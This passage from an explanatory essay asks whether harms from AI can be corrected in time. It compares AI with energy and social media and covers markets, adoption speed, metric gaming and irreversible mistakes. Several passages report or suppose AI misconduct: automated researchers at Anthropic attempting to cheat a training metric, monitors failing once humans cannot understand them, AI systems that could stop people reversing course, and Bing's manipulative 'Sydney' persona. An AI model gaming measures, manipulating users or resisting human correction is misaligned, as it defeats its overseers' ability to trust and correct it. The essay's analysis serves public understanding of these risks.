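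Past predictions that machines would make workers redundant have also failed. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, recall that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that automation would soon leave most people without productive work. Instead, over the next forty years, workers' share of income reached its highest and steadiest recorded level in developed countries. Siddarth and colleagues attribute this partly to full-employment policies and strong unions, and say the share has fallen since the mid-1970s because automation has displaced workers faster than new tasks have appeared. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to harder ones, whereas AI might do the harder ones too.

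*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such gradual scenarios assume that technical progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. AI development depends on stable power supplies, wealthy investors and working courts. If AI damaged those badly enough, its own progress could stall before people lost control.

### Markets, customers and the law

Optimists about commerce point out that a company that ignores its customers usually loses them to a rival, and that it must also obey the law. If this continues, the values that AI products express will depend mainly on customers and regulators, and only slightly on developers' personal beliefs. AI would improve through a long series of competing products rather than through a single decisive invention whose makers could impose their values on everyone.

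This eases the fear that a few executives will write their own beliefs into AI systems that everyone uses. The history of social media offers less reassurance, because customers, advertisers and the law also shaped Facebook's feed. AI also affects people who don't pay for it. If an employer buys a system to screen job applications, the developer has a commercial reason to satisfy the employer but not the rejected applicants.

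The argument also depends on competition, but training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that the AI industry is highly innovative despite having few companies, and that some market power might help by making innovation more profitable. They may well be right about innovation, but social media companies also innovated rapidly, often by finding new ways to hold users' attention. Market power could help or harm wider values, because a company without close rivals can more easily afford to give up revenue for safety, but also to ignore complaints.

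### Whether adoption is slow enough to allow correction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and from reorganising work around those products. Productivity statistics barely changed for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they gained much from electricity. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

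Narayanan and Kapoor also think that carelessness often loses money. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after safety failures. This is a small sample, and Waymo may have led because it had better technology. Cruise's case does show that a regulator can punish carelessness when it can credibly threaten to take a company's cars off the road.

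Narayanan and Kapoor are much less optimistic about social media. They say that market forces failed to align revenue with social benefit and that regulators acted too slowly. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately, but nobody can trace a teenager's depression to a feed with the same confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so even though they argue against alarm, they predict that part of the pattern will recur.

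In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are limits on how fast it can progress. Evidence from programming partly supports each side. Spending on AI tools soared at the software company that He and colleagues studied, so adoption there was fast. But in the larger study by Demirer and colleagues, AI raised coding activity much more than it raised published releases, so the tools spread faster than their effects.

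Slow adoption also protects people unevenly. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before using it, while a lonely teenager can start confiding in a chatbot immediately. The delay is longest in institutions that are already careful and shortest for the consumer products that most resemble social media.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that criminals can use AI without waiting for institutions to reorganise. They prefer resilience, meaning preparation that limits the harm from any source, to restrictions on what AI companies may release. For example, a government could help hospitals find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to prepare, and they concede that the American government has invested too little in such measures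 and is bad at the cooperation they require.

### The risk of steering in the wrong direction

The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, warns that intervening to redirect AI could itself do damage. Its *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* notes that Theodore Maiman, the inventor of the laser, described it in 1964 as "a solution seeking a problem". An official who judged lasers by their uses then would have missed their later use in surgery, barcode scanners and modern telecommunications.

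The article is mainly a reply to economists who want governments to discourage "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create new jobs. Self-checkout machines are the usual example. To identify such a technology in advance, officials would have to predict how companies will use it, how that will affect employment in other industries, and which later inventions it will make possible.

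Automatic telephone switching displaced many of the women who had worked as operators, and those who found new jobs often earned less. But younger women found other work, and the switches led to the digital networks people use now. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that governments should help displaced workers and not interfere with the technology.

That objection is strong against picking technologies but weaker against charging for harm. Acemoglu answered a similar criticism by saying that officials can tax a measured externality without choosing between inventions. Surat's regulators set a limit on dust without deciding how any factory should meet it. To do the same for AI, a government would have to measure a harm well enough to charge for it. It can do that for stolen money or a crashed car, but not for growing dependence on a chatbot.

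Siddarth and colleagues argue that AI's direction isn't neutral even when the technology is left alone, because investors and laboratories already steer it by judging it on how well it imitates or surpasses people. That standard favours replacing workers over helping them. Siddarth and colleagues want funders to support a wider range of approaches. The Economic Innovation Group accepts that governments influence technology through research grants, so the two sides disagree less about funding than about controlling products.

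### Energy, social media and AI compared

| | Energy | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Customers, through regulated charges or market prices | Mainly advertisers | Businesses and subscribers, increasingly advertisers, and investors |
| How visible quality is | Blackouts are obvious; overpayment and fine dust are not | Users know what they enjoy, but not how it affects them | Obvious for code that fails; hard to judge for personal advice |
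| How fast harm appears | Seconds for a blackout, decades for climate change | Weeks to years, and researchers dispute the cause | Days for flattery, perhaps years for dependence |
| How easily users leave | Network customers would have to move house | Easily in principle, but at a social cost | Easily for most people, less so for a company that builds its work around one model |
| Who can impose a remedy | Regulators who set prices and rules | The platforms, and more slowly regulators and courts | Developers, and more slowly courts and legislators |
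| How reversible the damage is | Bills can fall, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | A ranking can change in a day, but habits and opinions may not | A developer can withdraw a model it runs itself, but not one that people have downloaded |

AI compares well on two of these points. Most chatbot users can switch to a rival without leaving their friends behind, and a developer can replace a bad model within days, as OpenAI did. Either advantage could shrink. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations is harder to leave. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who avoid AI to become cut off as more social and cultural life passes through it, which would recreate the trap that students described with TikTok.

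The quality of AI is not clearly easier to judge than that of other products. Businesses can often check what they buy, which makes AI more like electricity than a social media feed. But expert advice from a model is most useful to people who cannot judge it for themselves.

### Cheaper ways to measure wider values

AI could make it easier to measure the goals that proxies stand in for. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the planner lost 2.39 units of value by ignoring beauty, but taking it into account would have used up 3 units. If AI reduced that to 1 unit, the planner should stop using the proxy. Language models have already made one such measurement practical by labelling the values in social media posts, which let researchers rerank people's feeds by the values they chose.

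Edelman and colleagues want to go further with what they call thick models of value. These are structured descriptions of what people care about that include the reasons behind a value and its social setting, and that separate lasting values from impulses, addictions and slogans. A record of choices cannot do this, because someone who puts work before family leaves the same record whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. Written principles can be too vague. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether it should supply them, explain the ideas or refuse.

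An experiment by Oliver Klingefjord and co-authors shows how such a model might work. A chatbot interviewed Americans about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with a position, such as following the Bible. The chatbot then asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, and several arrived at less divisive answers, such as whether the girl could talk to people with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. The researchers combined these judgements into a network to find the values that the group considered wisest. Of the participants, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

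That is encouraging about legitimacy, but people can find a process fair without getting better advice from a chatbot that follows its results. The chatbot that conducted the interviews could also have nudged people toward agreement. Edelman and colleagues call the whole approach "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

Someone must also have a reason to use better measurements. Edelman and colleagues propose intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they improved members' lives. An AI company might earn more when its users kept up their friendships and less when they just spent longer chatting. This would address a weakness of social media, where the money comes from advertisers, who have no reason to pay for friendship. But suppliers would gain from anything that improved their assessments, including coaching users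 on how to answer. The intermediary would therefore have to keep control of the measurement, as Gujarat's regulator did when it stopped factories choosing their own auditors.

### Gaming a measure faster than people can revise it

AI can also help companies exploit a measure. Suppose gaming makes a metric drift from its goal by *g* points a year, and regulators remove the gap every *T* years. Just before each revision, the gap reaches

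*g* × *T*.

The gap between official and real fuel use in Europe grew by about 4 points a year after the carbon rules arrived. At that rate, the gap would reach 40 points if regulators revised the rule every ten years. If AI made gaming the rule ten times as fast, they would have to revise it every year to keep the gap from exceeding 40 points. Whether AI makes the largest gap wider or narrower therefore depends on whether it speeds up gaming or revision more.

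Companies trying to game public rules probably have an advantage over regulators. A company needs to find only one loophole, and it can test thousands of ideas in simulation. A regulator has to consult the people a new rule affects, and AI cannot shorten the time they need to understand it and object. Spain took four years to approve new voltage rules, and drafting them was not the main delay.

Developers inside an AI company have a better chance of correcting a flawed metric because they can change a training score the same day they discover a problem and set other models to watch for cheating. For example, when Anthropic's automated researchers tried to cheat, none of the attempts became a reported result.

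In *What failure looks like*, Christiano objects that a monitor works only while it understands more than the system it watches. If people can no longer understand either one, they have to judge the monitor by how well it appears to perform, which is another proxy.

### What would make an early mistake permanent

A mistake becomes permanent when nobody can reverse it, or when the people who want to reverse it no longer have the power. Downloadable models are an example of the first problem, because a developer cannot recall the copies. Skills can also disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that AI might soon do. If a country stopped training air traffic controllers and later found that its automated system had a dangerous flaw, it might have to keep using the system for years while it trained replacements.

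A model's behaviour can carry over into later models even after it is withdrawn. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and developers later trained new models on text that included them. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, Meta. The example shows how a mistake can spread, but not that it has to last, because the harm was small and developers now train against the behaviour.

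Losing the ability to reverse course would be more serious. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world in which AI systems do almost everything. People who wanted to reverse this would have no other way to run the economy, and the systems could stop them. Political change could become harder too. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers know this. A government with automated security forces would have less to fear from protesters, whether or not the machines worked as intended.

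Democracies normally rely on one institution to correct another, but each can also make the others worse. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent money for decades to influence governments and public opinion. A remedy can also create a new weakness. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would make up for lost wages, but people who had once funded their government would then depend on it.

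Hasty regulation can also be hard to undo. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, blames late regulation of social media for entrenched market power and "near irreversible harms". The Economic Innovation Group fears that regulating AI early could also entrench market power, because large developers know more than officials and could shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

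Working courts and elections make either mistake easier to undo. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how court rulings and executive action reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Reversing the policy required judges and officials who could act against it, and citizens who could press them to.

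Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking people's influence before it disappears. Governments could publish the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular culture that people create. These figures might reveal a decline in that influence that a growing economy would hide. They would be less reliable as legal targets, because a company required to keep people in charge of its decisions could comply by paying one employee to approve hundreds of AI recommendations an hour.
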